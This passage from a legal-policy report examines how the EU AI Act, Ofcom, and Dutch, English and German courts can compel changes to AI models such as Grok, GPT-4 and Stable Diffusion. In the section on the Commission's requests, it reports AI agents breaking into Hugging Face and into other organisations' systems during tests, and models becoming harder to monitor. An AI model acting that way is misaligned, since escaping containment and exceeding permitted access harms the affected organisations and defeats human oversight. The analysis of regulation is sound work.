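For example, suppose that training a model took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A firm in Lyon that fine-tunes the model with 3 × 10²¹ FLOP does not become its provider, because the threshold is a third of the original compute, or 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over 3,300 times what the firm used. For a firm that cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the model poses a systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP if it doesn't.

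When the Commission published the compute test, it acknowledged that few modifications would meet it. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, argue that regulators like technical properties such as compute because they are easy to measure, but that these properties are often poor proxies for harm. Removing a model's safeguards, for example, takes very little compute, so someone who makes a safe model dangerous will usually not count as its provider. The original developer will still be the provider, even though it may have no control over the altered copy. The test is only indicative, so the Commission could depart from it in a serious enough case, but the firm that modified the model would then have a good argument that it had relied on the guidelines.

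### What the authorised representative can do

Article 54 requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative inside it before placing a general-purpose model on the market. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses a systemic risk. The representative can be a specialist company. Mätzler, who wrote *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, founded a firm that does this work for model providers.

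The representative must check that the provider has drawn up its technical documentation, keep a copy for ten years, hand over documents on a reasoned request, and cooperate with the AI Office in any action the Office takes on the model. The AI Office may also write to the representative instead of the provider, which avoids the kind of dispute over service of documents that 4chan raised against Ofcom.

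But a representative cannot halt a model, because Article 54 gives it no control over weights, servers or customer accounts. The fines in Article 101 apply only to providers. If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act, it must end its mandate and tell the AI Office why. The Commission may therefore lose its contact in the EU just when a provider refuses to comply. The provider would then probably be breaking Article 54 as well, which would give the Commission another reason to fine it but no way to reach it.

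### From a question to an order

According to JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*, only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, while national authorities are responsible for most other cases. The Commission normally begins with a request for information. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required and the deadline, according to the European Commission's *Article 91* page.

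If the answers are insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code. Independent experts may do the testing on its behalf, according to the Act's recitals (Springlex, 2024). An alert from the Act's scientific panel, a group of outside experts, may also lead to an evaluation.

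Next comes Article 93. On the European Commission's *Article 93* page, which has the text as at 27 July 2026, the Commission may request a provider to:

- take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the representative;
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about it;
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

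The mildest item on this list leaves out Article 55, which contains the safety duties, so the Commission apparently has to evaluate a model before it can request a better filter. Withdrawal has no such precondition, only the general requirement that a measure be "necessary and appropriate". Taken literally, the list lets the Commission withdraw a model on less evidence than it needs to have one improved. The EU's courts would probably not accept this, because they require measures to be proportionate.

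Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently ignores such a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. The same maximum applies if a provider ignores a request for information, gives misleading answers or obstructs an evaluation, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. Before fining a provider, the Commission must show it the preliminary findings and hear its reply. The Court of Justice can cancel or reduce the fine. Article 101, as adopted in 2024, has no daily penalty for continued non-compliance.

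The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it requests a measure. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the case. This seems the most likely way for the Commission to get a model modified, since only the developer can retrain it. Commerce and Anthropic reached a similar deal in June, but no statute set out a procedure for it.

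The Commission depends heavily on companies for the evidence in its cases. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, complains that the AI Office enforces the rules using definitions it has little control over, because providers partly decide what counts as safe and when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make those choices visible. The Commission is also building secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on what companies tell it, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

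### What withdrawal and recall would reach

Article 93 concerns the EU market. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* includes the Act's definition of making a model available, which is to supply it for distribution or use on that market in the course of a commercial activity. If the Commission had a model withdrawn, its developer could still serve customers in Texas or Tokyo, apparently even from a data centre in Frankfurt, because the location of the machine doesn't put the service on the EU market.

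Such an order would probably affect only users in Europe in practice too. Unlike nationality, which Anthropic couldn't check in June, a user's rough location is easy to tell from billing and network addresses, and online services routinely block whole countries. Some Europeans would get round the block with a VPN, which makes a connection appear to come from elsewhere.

The meaning of "recall" is less clear, because Article 3 of the Act defines recall and withdrawal only for AI *systems*, not models. Recalling a system means getting it returned to the provider, taken out of service or disabled once deployers have it. Withdrawing a system means keeping it from reaching the market while it is in the supply chain. The same article's definition of "placing on the market" does mention models.

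This gap hardly matters for a model that customers can only use over an API, because the developer both withdraws and recalls it by cutting off its European accounts. It matters for, say, a Spanish bank that has licensed a copy of the weights and runs it on its own servers. Withdrawal would stop new sales but leave the bank's copy running. Recall, if it means the same for models as for AI systems, would require getting that copy returned or disabled. But Article 93 applies to the developer, not the bank, so a recall would work only if the developer could disable the copy remotely or had a contractual right to demand it back.

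The Commission cannot withdraw a model that its developer has never offered in Europe. This includes models that a company uses only in its own research, which may be its most capable.

### An American developer that refuses

Suppose an American developer runs its model on servers in Ohio and has no office, staff or property in the EU, only a representative in Brussels. An unrelated American cloud company sells access to the model through a subsidiary in Dublin, and a firm in Lyon has built the model into software for hospitals. After an evaluation, the Commission wants the model withdrawn from the EU market.

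| Party | Role under the Act | Who can order what | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer in Ohio | Provider of the model | The Commission can request restriction, withdrawal or recall, backed by fines | The model, in the EU or everywhere |
| Representative in Brussels | Authorised representative | The AI Office can request documents and cooperation | Nothing |
| Cloud subsidiary in Dublin | Apparently none, if it only resells access to the model | No one under Article 93 | Access for its own customers |
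| Software firm in Lyon | Provider of an AI system | A French authority can order the product corrected, withdrawn or recalled | Its own product |

The Act defines importers and distributors as companies that handle AI systems, so a company that sells only access to somebody else's model seems to be neither. If the subsidiary sold a finished chatbot instead, an Irish authority could act against it as an importer or distributor. The cloud company might become a provider if it sold the model under its own name, so it has a reason to keep the developer's name on it.

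To act against the hospital software, the French authority has to find that the software itself breaks the rules for systems or presents a risk. It can't simply pass on the Commission's order. Many of those rules don't apply yet, because a package of amendments has postponed most requirements for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. One postponed requirement is that people be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure. Perez criticises it for rarely specifying who may press the button or when.

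If the developer ignores the request, the Commission can fine it. Under the EU treaties, courts in any member state will enforce the fine against the developer's property in that state. American courts would ordinarily refuse, for the reasons already given about foreign public law. But it is hard to sell in Europe without having assets there. If the Dublin subsidiary owes the developer for last month's sales, that debt is arguably an Irish asset, and an Irish court might let the Commission claim it. The developer could avoid this by having the American parent collect the money and pay the developer in the United States.

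The Commission has authority over the developer but cannot reach it, and Article 93 gives it no authority over the subsidiary, which is within reach and could cut off its EU customers the same day. The subsidiary would probably stop selling anyway, because its parent's business in Europe is worth far more than one model. The firm in Lyon would then have to find another model or buy access directly from Ohio, which the Commission couldn't physically prevent.

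### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission's only formal steps so far have been requests for information. Mätzler dates the first request to 24 August, while Mondaq dates it to 29 August. The earlier date fits better with Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its powers that week. The later date fell on the weekend when Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, posted about the requests on LinkedIn.

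According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen said that one set of questions, about safety, went to around ten companies with the most advanced models, and another, about copyright and training data, went to around twenty. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients. Mondaq says more than thirty companies received the copyright questions alone, but Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* gives the Commission's total for both sets as more than thirty, which is closer to Virkkunen's count. The safety questions covered security, testing by outside experts and monitoring after release.

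The AI Office titled these letters "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company may decline to answer a simple request about an AI system but can be fined for ignoring a request about a general-purpose model.

The AI Office then became occupied with two sets of incidents from that summer. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, warned that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", quoted in KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). He was replying to a journalist, and his warning did not begin any procedure.

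It is unclear whether there was a separate round of requests in October. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating both companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays Euronews' account that the companies had volunteered documents that the AI Office found insufficient, and that requests followed. But when Virkkunen described the sequence of events to Portuguese journalists in November, she mentioned only the August requests and a new set of questions.

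The Commission sent those new questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on Friday 6 November. According to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, it asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. She also said that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

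KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that each company received two requests and that both companies' replies arrived on 24 November. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only the requests. By then the Commission had not announced an evaluation under Article 92, a measure under Article 93 or a fine. Its investigation of X over the chatbot Grok is separate and falls under the Digital Services Act.

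### Whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test

If proceedings open, the companies will probably argue that the Act doesn't cover what happened. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. This exclusion also casts doubt on the claim in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) that the Commission can evaluate models before release.

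Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that the Act becomes applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. That second point is hard to find in the Act's text. A model that breaks into a company's servers has affected the company, but nobody has supplied the model to the company in the course of a commercial activity.

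A better argument rests on Article 55, which obliges providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's development as well as its sale or use. If a company already sells a model in Europe and then tests that model carelessly, the Commission can argue that the company breached an existing duty. Bloomberg's sources describe the case in similar terms, as a possible failure of risk assessment during internal research. The argument is weaker for a model that the developer had not yet released anywhere. Even if the Commission won, it would get a fine and perhaps better testing, but withdrawing a model from sale would not stop another test in California.

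### Geographical gaps and the pull of the market

A developer can use the Act's geographical limits by selling a model everywhere except the EU, releasing it there a year later, or keeping its strongest model for internal work and selling Europeans a weaker one. It can also exclude the EU in its licence, in which case a European company that builds the model into a product anyway takes on the provider's duties. The Act's rules for AI systems also apply to a provider abroad if people in the EU use the system's output, but its rules for models have no equivalent provision. A developer that stays out of the European market may still have AI agents that can reach European servers. According to Punto Informatico, the incidents Virkkunen listed for the scientific panel included attacks on European sites.

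The usual reply is that the EU is too large a market to give up. Suppose a developer earns 15% of its revenue there. The maximum fine would cost it 3% of one year's turnover, while losing the market would cost it 15% every year. It would have a strong incentive to comply even if no American court would collect the fine. In a related pattern that the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect, companies often apply European rules worldwide because a single product is cheaper to run than two. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Act's code of practice, reported incidents and answered the Commission's questions.

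This reply seems right about documents, tests and filters, which cost a developer little compared with its European sales, but it is less convincing about halts. A developer can cut off Europe without building a second product, so the Brussels effect gives it no reason to halt the model anywhere else. The threat of exclusion also loses its force once the Commission has carried it out, and it never applied to models that a developer doesn't want to sell in Europe.

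The Commission might also be unwilling to use this power. Withdrawing a leading model would hurt the European companies that rely on it, and Virkkunen has said that Europe must speed up work on its own models to avoid depending on American and Chinese ones. President Trump already accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expects formal proceedings to add to the tension. Three civil-society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, have urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market. Their open letter, which Uuk summarises, also asks the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims about compute use and test results, because the most demanding duties currently depend on the providers' own declarations.

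## How several countries forced changes to Grok

Five months before Commerce cut off Fable 5, an outcry from governments and campaigners in several countries led xAI, Elon Musk's American AI company, to change its chatbot Grok for users worldwide. These governments and campaigners had no control over the model's weights.

On about 29 December 2025, Musk announced that users of X, his social network, could have Grok edit any picture posted there. Many used it to undress the people in the pictures. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced around 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. These figures appear in the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026), the best public record of which company did what.

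### Which company controlled what

X.AI LLC, in California, developed, trained and maintained Grok, including its safeguards. X Internet Unlimited Company (XIUC), in Dublin, operated X in the European Economic Area and Britain. X Corp., in Texas, operated X everywhere else. People could use Grok inside X, on Grok's own website or in a separate app.

XIUC could remove Grok from X in Europe, but Grok's website and app would have kept running. Nothing in the judgment suggests that XIUC could change the model, whereas X.AI could change Grok everywhere. The judge did not identify who owned the servers, and the regulators and the court dealt with the developer and the platform, not with a host.

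### The changes of January 2026

X began by warning users through its Safety account at the start of January that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). X.AI also strengthened its filters against sexualised images of children on or around 4 January, its lawyers said.

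*UK communication regulator Ofcom takes aim at Grok* (Lyons, 2026) reported that Ofcom had contacted both X and xAI. Ofcom contacted them on 5 January and gave X until 9 January to explain what it had done to protect British users. That same week the European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*.

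Around the day of Ofcom's deadline, the companies restricted image generation to paying users. Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January. Two days later X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Ofcom (2026) welcomed the measure but kept its investigation open. On 16 January the Guardian reported that its journalists could still turn photographs of clothed women into videos of them stripping to bikinis and post the results on X.

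The companies' lawyers said that by 20 January the restrictions on images of real people in revealing clothing applied worldwide, inside X and on Grok's website. They did not mention the separate app, an omission that the Dutch judge later found hard to understand.

These changes affected who could use the image tool and which requests it would carry out. The lawyers mentioned filters on users' requests but no retraining, and as far as outsiders can tell, the model's weights stayed the same.

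### What Ofcom could demand

Ofcom is investigating X under the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, take steps to keep people in Britain from seeing it, and remove it quickly once they know about it. According to Mann (2026), in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*, Ofcom can require a company to take specific steps and can fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance, Ofcom can also ask a court for measures like those it could seek against 4chan, including an order for internet providers to block access.

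A block would cut off users in Britain from all of X, including the parts unrelated to Grok, unless they used a VPN, but it would not change X or Grok. The court would have to find the order appropriate and proportionate to preventing significant harm in Britain. *X under formal UK probe over Grok's sexualized images* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that Ofcom had signalled caution about blocking X since the day it opened the case.

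Blocking X would also leave Grok's own website and app available. Ofcom had no clear power over those, because the Act has gaps in how it covers chatbots. In January, Ofcom said publicly that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone service, and on 3 February it published a further explanation of the Act's limits.

Ofcom still obtained changes from xAI. In its October update, Ofcom reported that xAI had responded to its contacts early in the year by stopping people from using standalone Grok to generate or view images of real people in revealing clothing. xAI later restricted pornography for people whose IP addresses suggested they were in the UK. It also stopped its companion chatbots, such as Ani, from having sexually explicit conversations with British users.

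A company can change a model's behavior in one territory without building a second model. It can use the same weights for requests from London and New York, with software around the model applying a stricter rule to those from London. Users can usually get around such a rule with a VPN, but a VPN doesn't help if the rule applies to everybody.

By October Ofcom had finished gathering evidence on X but had not issued even a provisional decision. Its investigation had also found that some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their age, a separate problem that X had fixed.

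### What the Commission could demand

On 26 January the European Commission opened its own investigation of X, announced in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission is examining whether X did this for Grok and whether it submitted a risk report before adding Grok's new functions.

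This makes the boundary between the companies important. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three published annual risk reports assessed Grok. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a system related to it, so X should have assessed it whichever company built it. This seems right for a chatbot that users can summon from any post. The argument is harder to apply to someone who uses only the separate app and never visits X.

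On 3 December, Vergnolle still described the investigation as unfinished. The Commission has obtained changes from X in another case under the same Act. In July it accepted X's plan to correct breaches concerning its advertising archive and researchers' access to data (Pala, 2026, *EU Commission accepts X action plan to address bloc's digital rules breaches*). X got six months to carry out the plan and must submit an independent audit. Those changes concern X's own website, but if the Commission wants Grok's filters improved, X will have to get xAI to improve them or remove Grok from the platform.

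### The Dutch injunction

The only court order against Grok's image tool in these disputes came from a private lawsuit. *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online sexual abuse, sued after it concluded that regulators were moving too slowly. The foundation applied for interim relief on 19 February and won on 26 March.

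The companies agreed that Grok shouldn't produce such images and argued that their safeguards already prevented it. On 9 March, the day the companies' lawyers met Offlimits to discuss those safeguards, Offlimits staff used Grok to turn a photograph of a real man into a video of him undressing. Grok did not check whether he had consented. The staff also used it to produce sexualised images of a fictional girl who, they said, looked about 14. The companies repeated the prompts and reported that the version of Grok inside X refused them, but they had not tested prompts that mentioned a child's age, because such prompts are prohibited. The judge found reasonable doubt about whether the safeguards worked.

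He also rejected the argument that users make the images and Grok is only their tool. An injunction did not depend on whether X.AI was itself liable for the images. X.AI controlled what Grok could do, so it was the right company to receive an order to prevent them.

The judge had authority over X.AI, an American developer, partly because the company's European privacy policy named it as responsible for handling Dutch residents' personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, lets people sue such a company where they live. For images of fictional children, which may involve nobody's personal data, the judge relied on Dutch tort law.

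He gave each company an order that matched its role:

- X.AI may not generate or distribute images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their express consent, or produce or offer child sexual abuse material in the Netherlands.
- XIUC may not offer Grok on X while Grok breaches either prohibition.
- X Corp. may not offer Grok on X while Grok breaches the first prohibition. The judge held that he had no jurisdiction over the distribution of fictional images outside the Netherlands.

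Each of the three companies must pay Offlimits €100,000 for every day it disobeys the order, up to €10 million. The order specifies what Grok may not produce, but the companies can choose whether to comply by retraining the model, improving its filters or removing the function.

The money would be easiest to collect from XIUC, since EU rules generally make a Dutch judgment enforceable in Ireland. An American court might refuse to collect from the other two because it considers the payments penalties, even though they go to a private foundation. Welingelichte Kringen's *Verbod op uitkleedfunctie Grok is baanbrekend, zegt Offlimits* quotes Robbert Hoving, the foundation's director, as "100 percent" certain that Grok's makers would appeal. There appears to be no public report of an appeal or of any penalty paid.

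### Whether the Dutch order applies worldwide

Accounts differ on whether the ban on Grok's undressing function applies worldwide. According to Metronieuws' *Rechter verbiedt uitkleedfunctie in chatbot Grok* (2026), which carries a Dutch news agency's report, the claimants asked for a worldwide ban and the judge did not grant one. Offlimits (2026) announced that Grok could no longer offer the function anywhere in the world, because Grok doesn't check where the people in the pictures live.

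The agency is right about the wording, but Offlimits has a good point about compliance. Suppose a man in Texas uploads a photograph of a woman who lives in Utrecht and asks Grok to undress her. The prohibition covers that image even if neither the user nor the server is in the Netherlands. Blocking Dutch IP addresses would not help, because the rule depends on where the woman lives, which a photograph rarely shows. X.AI could ask for proof of consent or residence, but disabling the function for everyone would be simpler. Anthropic had a similar problem in June, when it couldn't separate foreign users from Americans.

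The order on child sexual abuse material is different because it concerns what happens in the Netherlands. X.AI could try to comply by using filters that apply only there, but it would have little reason to want looser filters elsewhere.

### What the merger with SpaceX changes

In 2026 xAI merged into SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and Ofcom now calls it SpaceXAI. The Dutch order names X.AI LLC. If only that company's name or owners have changed, the order still binds it because it is the same legal person. If the group moved Grok's weights and staff to another company, that company could argue that no court had ordered it to do anything. Offlimits would then have to show that the new company had inherited X.AI's obligations, or sue again.

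The order against XIUC would probably survive such a move better, because it forbids XIUC from offering Grok on X while Grok breaches the prohibitions, whoever develops it. It covers only Grok on X, however, so a complete remedy still needs an order against whichever company controls the model. Adding the parent company as a defendant could help if the parent can instruct that company, but owning the shares doesn't by itself show who operates the filters.

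### How much of this was compulsion

| Measure | Addressed to | Law | Effect on Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom's investigation | X | Online Safety Act | No decision by October; X announced filters two days after it opened |
| Ofcom's talks about standalone Grok | xAI | No clear power over image creation there | Filters on images of real people; later restrictions for UK users |
| Network block (not used) | British internet providers | Court order under the Online Safety Act | None; would cut access to X from Britain |
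| Commission's investigation | X | Digital Services Act | No decision by early December |
| Amsterdam injunction | X.AI, X Corp. and XIUC | GDPR and Dutch tort law | Binding limits on images, with the method left open |

Countries without Grok's weights still got it modified, if filters count as a modification. But the worldwide changes came in January, before any court had ordered them and before Ofcom or the Commission had found a breach. The Amsterdam judge attributed them to public outcry, while Ofcom credits its own contacts with xAI for the changes to standalone Grok. Both probably mattered, and the dates don't show how much each contributed. By 12 January, X knew that it faced a possible fine of a tenth of its revenue and that newspapers around the world were writing about undressed children.

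xAI restricted pornography only in Britain, which is better evidence of a regulator's influence than its worldwide restriction on undressing strangers in images. A worldwide scandal would probably have led to a worldwide change. The difference also suggests that a company will extend a local restriction to other countries when it gives up little by doing so. Hardly anyone will publicly defend undressing strangers, so xAI had little to lose by restricting it everywhere. Pornography is lawful for adults in many countries and attracts customers, so xAI had a reason to keep it available outside Britain.

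None of this pressure made the filters reliable. Offlimits got past them seven weeks after the companies said the filters applied worldwide, and Reuters also found Grok producing sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. Public pressure can get a company to announce a filter quickly, but someone has to test it. The Dutch order gave the companies a financial reason to care about the results.

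### Laws aimed at the image tool itself

xAI has continued to place responsibility on users. In July it sued a South Carolina man for allegedly making child sexual abuse material with Grok, its first lawsuit against a user, while facing other suits that blame the company, as Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, reported. Newer laws put the duty on whoever supplies the tool.

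Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems intended to make sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. It also bans putting systems on the EU market without reasonable safety measures against such use, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). Euronews (2026) reports a maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover and says national authorities can remove a system from the market. Unlike the Digital Services Act, the ban can apply to the supplier of standalone Grok without regulators first treating Grok as part of X. The dispute will probably be about what counts as a reasonable measure, since the companies' position in Amsterdam is that no safeguard can be perfect.

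The US state of Minnesota has its own ban on AI-generated fake nudes, the first of its kind in the country. xAI asked a federal court to set it aside on constitutional grounds. In September the judge left it in force while the case continues, according to Nieuws.nl's *Rechter handhaaft verbod AI-naaktbeelden in Minnesota* (2026). X.AI and X Corp. are both in the United States, so if the law survives the challenge, American courts can enforce it against them directly, without the Dutch court's difficulty of collecting from a company overseas.

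## Court orders against models trained or hosted abroad

The Amsterdam judge could restrict Grok's pictures without considering where X.AI had trained it. A copyright owner usually has to consider where a model was trained, because copyright is territorial and each country's law forbids unlicensed copying only within that country. Courts in London and Munich applied their national copyright laws to AI models a week apart in November 2025. The London claimant lost most of its case against a London developer, while the Munich claimant won an injunction against companies in Ireland and the United States.

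### Getty Images and the place of training

Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI, the London developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion, for copying millions of its photographs to train the model. The High Court did not decide that claim in *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025), handed down on 4 November, because Getty had dropped it. Downloading photographs to a training server copies them, but the British statute covers this only if it happens in the UK, and by the trial Getty accepted that it had no evidence of training there, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. A related claim about its database rights fell too. Getty also complained about pictures that Stable Diffusion produced, but the lawsuit led Stability to block the prompts in question, and Getty dropped that complaint before the court ruled on it, as SCL's *High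 Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case* recounts.

The parties then disagreed about how to record the abandoned claims. The High Court settled this in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, its ruling of 16 December 2025 on the form of the order. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith dismissed the claims because Getty had pursued them up to closing submissions at vast expense. She also had the order record that Getty had abandoned them, so that nobody in Britain or elsewhere could later suggest that the court had decided them. Whether training a model in Britain on unlicensed photographs infringes copyright is therefore still undecided.

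With its remaining copyright claim, Getty tried to hold Stability liable even if the training took place abroad. As Chambers' *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains, the UK statute also forbids importing or dealing in an article that the importer knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". An article made abroad counts as one if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty in effect asked the court to imagine that Stability had trained Stable Diffusion in the UK. If making the weights there would have infringed copyright, Getty argued, importing them was unlawful.

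The judge accepted that an article can be intangible, so a file of weights could be one. But she held that an infringing copy must have contained a copy at some point, and these weights never had. She described them as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt", as quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory. According to Simkins' *Secondary ruling in Getty's UK showdown with Stability AI*, it made no difference that exposure to infringing copies had altered the weights during training.

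The court had jurisdiction over Stability because it is an English company, but Getty had no British rule to rely on that covered what Stability had done abroad. Ofcom has the opposite problem with 4chan, because British rules cover the site but are hard to enforce against its operator.

The judge gave Getty permission to appeal because no court had considered what "infringing copy" means for an AI model and reasonable lawyers may differ. Hogan Lovells still listed the appeal as pending in July 2026. If Getty wins, a developer that trains abroad on unlicensed works will risk liability for infringement if it offers the weights for download in Britain. It could still keep the weights on a foreign server and sell access through an API, because no copy would enter the country.

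Getty won part of its trade mark claim, which concerned its watermarks in generated images. Stability gave the court an undertaking, a formal promise enforceable like a court order. Getty wanted the order to carry a penal notice, which warns that disobedience may be punished as contempt of court. The judge refused, partly because Stability had by then retired every version of the models concerned.

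### The song lyrics in GPT-4

GEMA, which licenses music for songwriters and publishers, sued in Munich over the lyrics of nine German songs. The published judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), omits the defendants' names, but CMS's *GEMA v OpenAI* identifies them as two OpenAI companies. The Irish company has offered ChatGPT in the European Economic Area since December 2023. The American company offered it there before then and supplies the phone app available in Germany.

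GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a named song were, without letting it search the web. It answered with recognisable lyrics, sometimes mixed with invented verses. OpenAI said GEMA had provoked these answers. To show how a user can do this, it submitted a riddle of thirteen questions whose answers, put together, gave lines from two of the songs. The judges thought the riddle helped GEMA, because GEMA's own questions were nothing like it. OpenAI did not dispute that the lyrics were in its training data, and the judges ruled out chance as an explanation for such long and complex texts. They concluded that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorised the lyrics.

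The judges then held that memorisation is copying. German law counts any physical fixation of a work as a copy if people can perceive the work from it, even if they need technical help. An MP3 file is a copy of a recording even though compression discards much of the sound. GEMA therefore did not have to show which of the model's numbers held which song. The judges also rejected OpenAI's defence under the EU's exception for text and data mining. The exception lets companies copy works to analyse them, but in the judges' view it does not cover a copy that stays in the finished model.

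OpenAI had described its weights as reflecting patterns learned from all the training data, much as Joanna Smith described Stable Diffusion's. The Munich judges said the description didn't matter, because the model reproduced the lyrics. The facts of the two cases also differed. Adde (2026), in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, stresses that the London finding rested on evidence that the weights had never stored Getty's photographs. An image model that reproduced a particular photograph on request would be a harder case for an English judge.

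The place of training hardly mattered in the Munich case because GEMA sued over the copies in the running models and over ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI ran the models on servers in several European countries, including Germany. EU rules apply the copyright law of the country for which the claimant seeks protection, in this case Germany. The court took jurisdiction over OpenAI's Irish company under EU rules and over its American one under German procedural law.

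The court made the same order against both companies. They may not reproduce the nine lyrics in language models without GEMA's consent, as they had in GPT-4 and GPT-4o, or reproduce them or make them available in a chatbot's answers. Each breach can bring a fine of up to €250,000 or detention of up to six months. The companies must also disclose their revenue from the infringements and pay damages. The group's parent company was not a defendant, and the court did not examine which of the two subsidiaries could retrain a model.

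### What OpenAI would have to do

The order forbids certain results but lets OpenAI choose how to prevent them. Its two prohibitions cover different parts of the service, so a step that satisfies one may not satisfy the other.

| Step | Copy in the weights | Lyrics in answers to German users |
|---|---|---|
| Filter the answers | Remains | Mostly blocked |
| Move the models off German servers | Remains, but outside Germany | Still available |
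| Retrain without the lyrics | Absent from the new model | The model can no longer recite them from memory |
| Buy a licence from GEMA | Becomes lawful | Become lawful |
| Withdraw the service and its servers from Germany | Remains elsewhere | Unavailable, except to people who evade the block |

Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* reads the first prohibition as covering storage on infrastructure in Germany. The operative part of the judgment names no territory, but this reading fits the court's use of German copyright law. If it is right, OpenAI could probably comply without changing the weights, by running the models from another country and filtering the answers that users in Germany receive. GEMA could then sue in that country. The Munich judges relied largely on EU directives, so a court in Dublin might well reach the same conclusion about servers in Ireland.

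OpenAI told the court that nobody yet knows how to remove a particular text from a trained model, and asked for at least six months to adapt. The judges replied that GEMA had sent its warning letter over a year earlier and that, by OpenAI's own account, training a new model takes six months. OpenAI also said it might have to close ChatGPT in Germany, and argued that this would be far out of proportion to a dispute over nine songs. The judges answered that injunctions always cause hardship, that other companies offered the same technology, and that OpenAI could buy a licence.

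German copyright law lets an infringer who was neither deliberate nor negligent pay compensation instead of obeying an injunction, if obeying would do it disproportionate harm. OpenAI could not use this either, because the judges found it at least negligent for having known about memorisation since 2021. That year, researchers published more than 600 passages of training data they had extracted word for word from GPT-2, and OpenAI had confirmed the matches.

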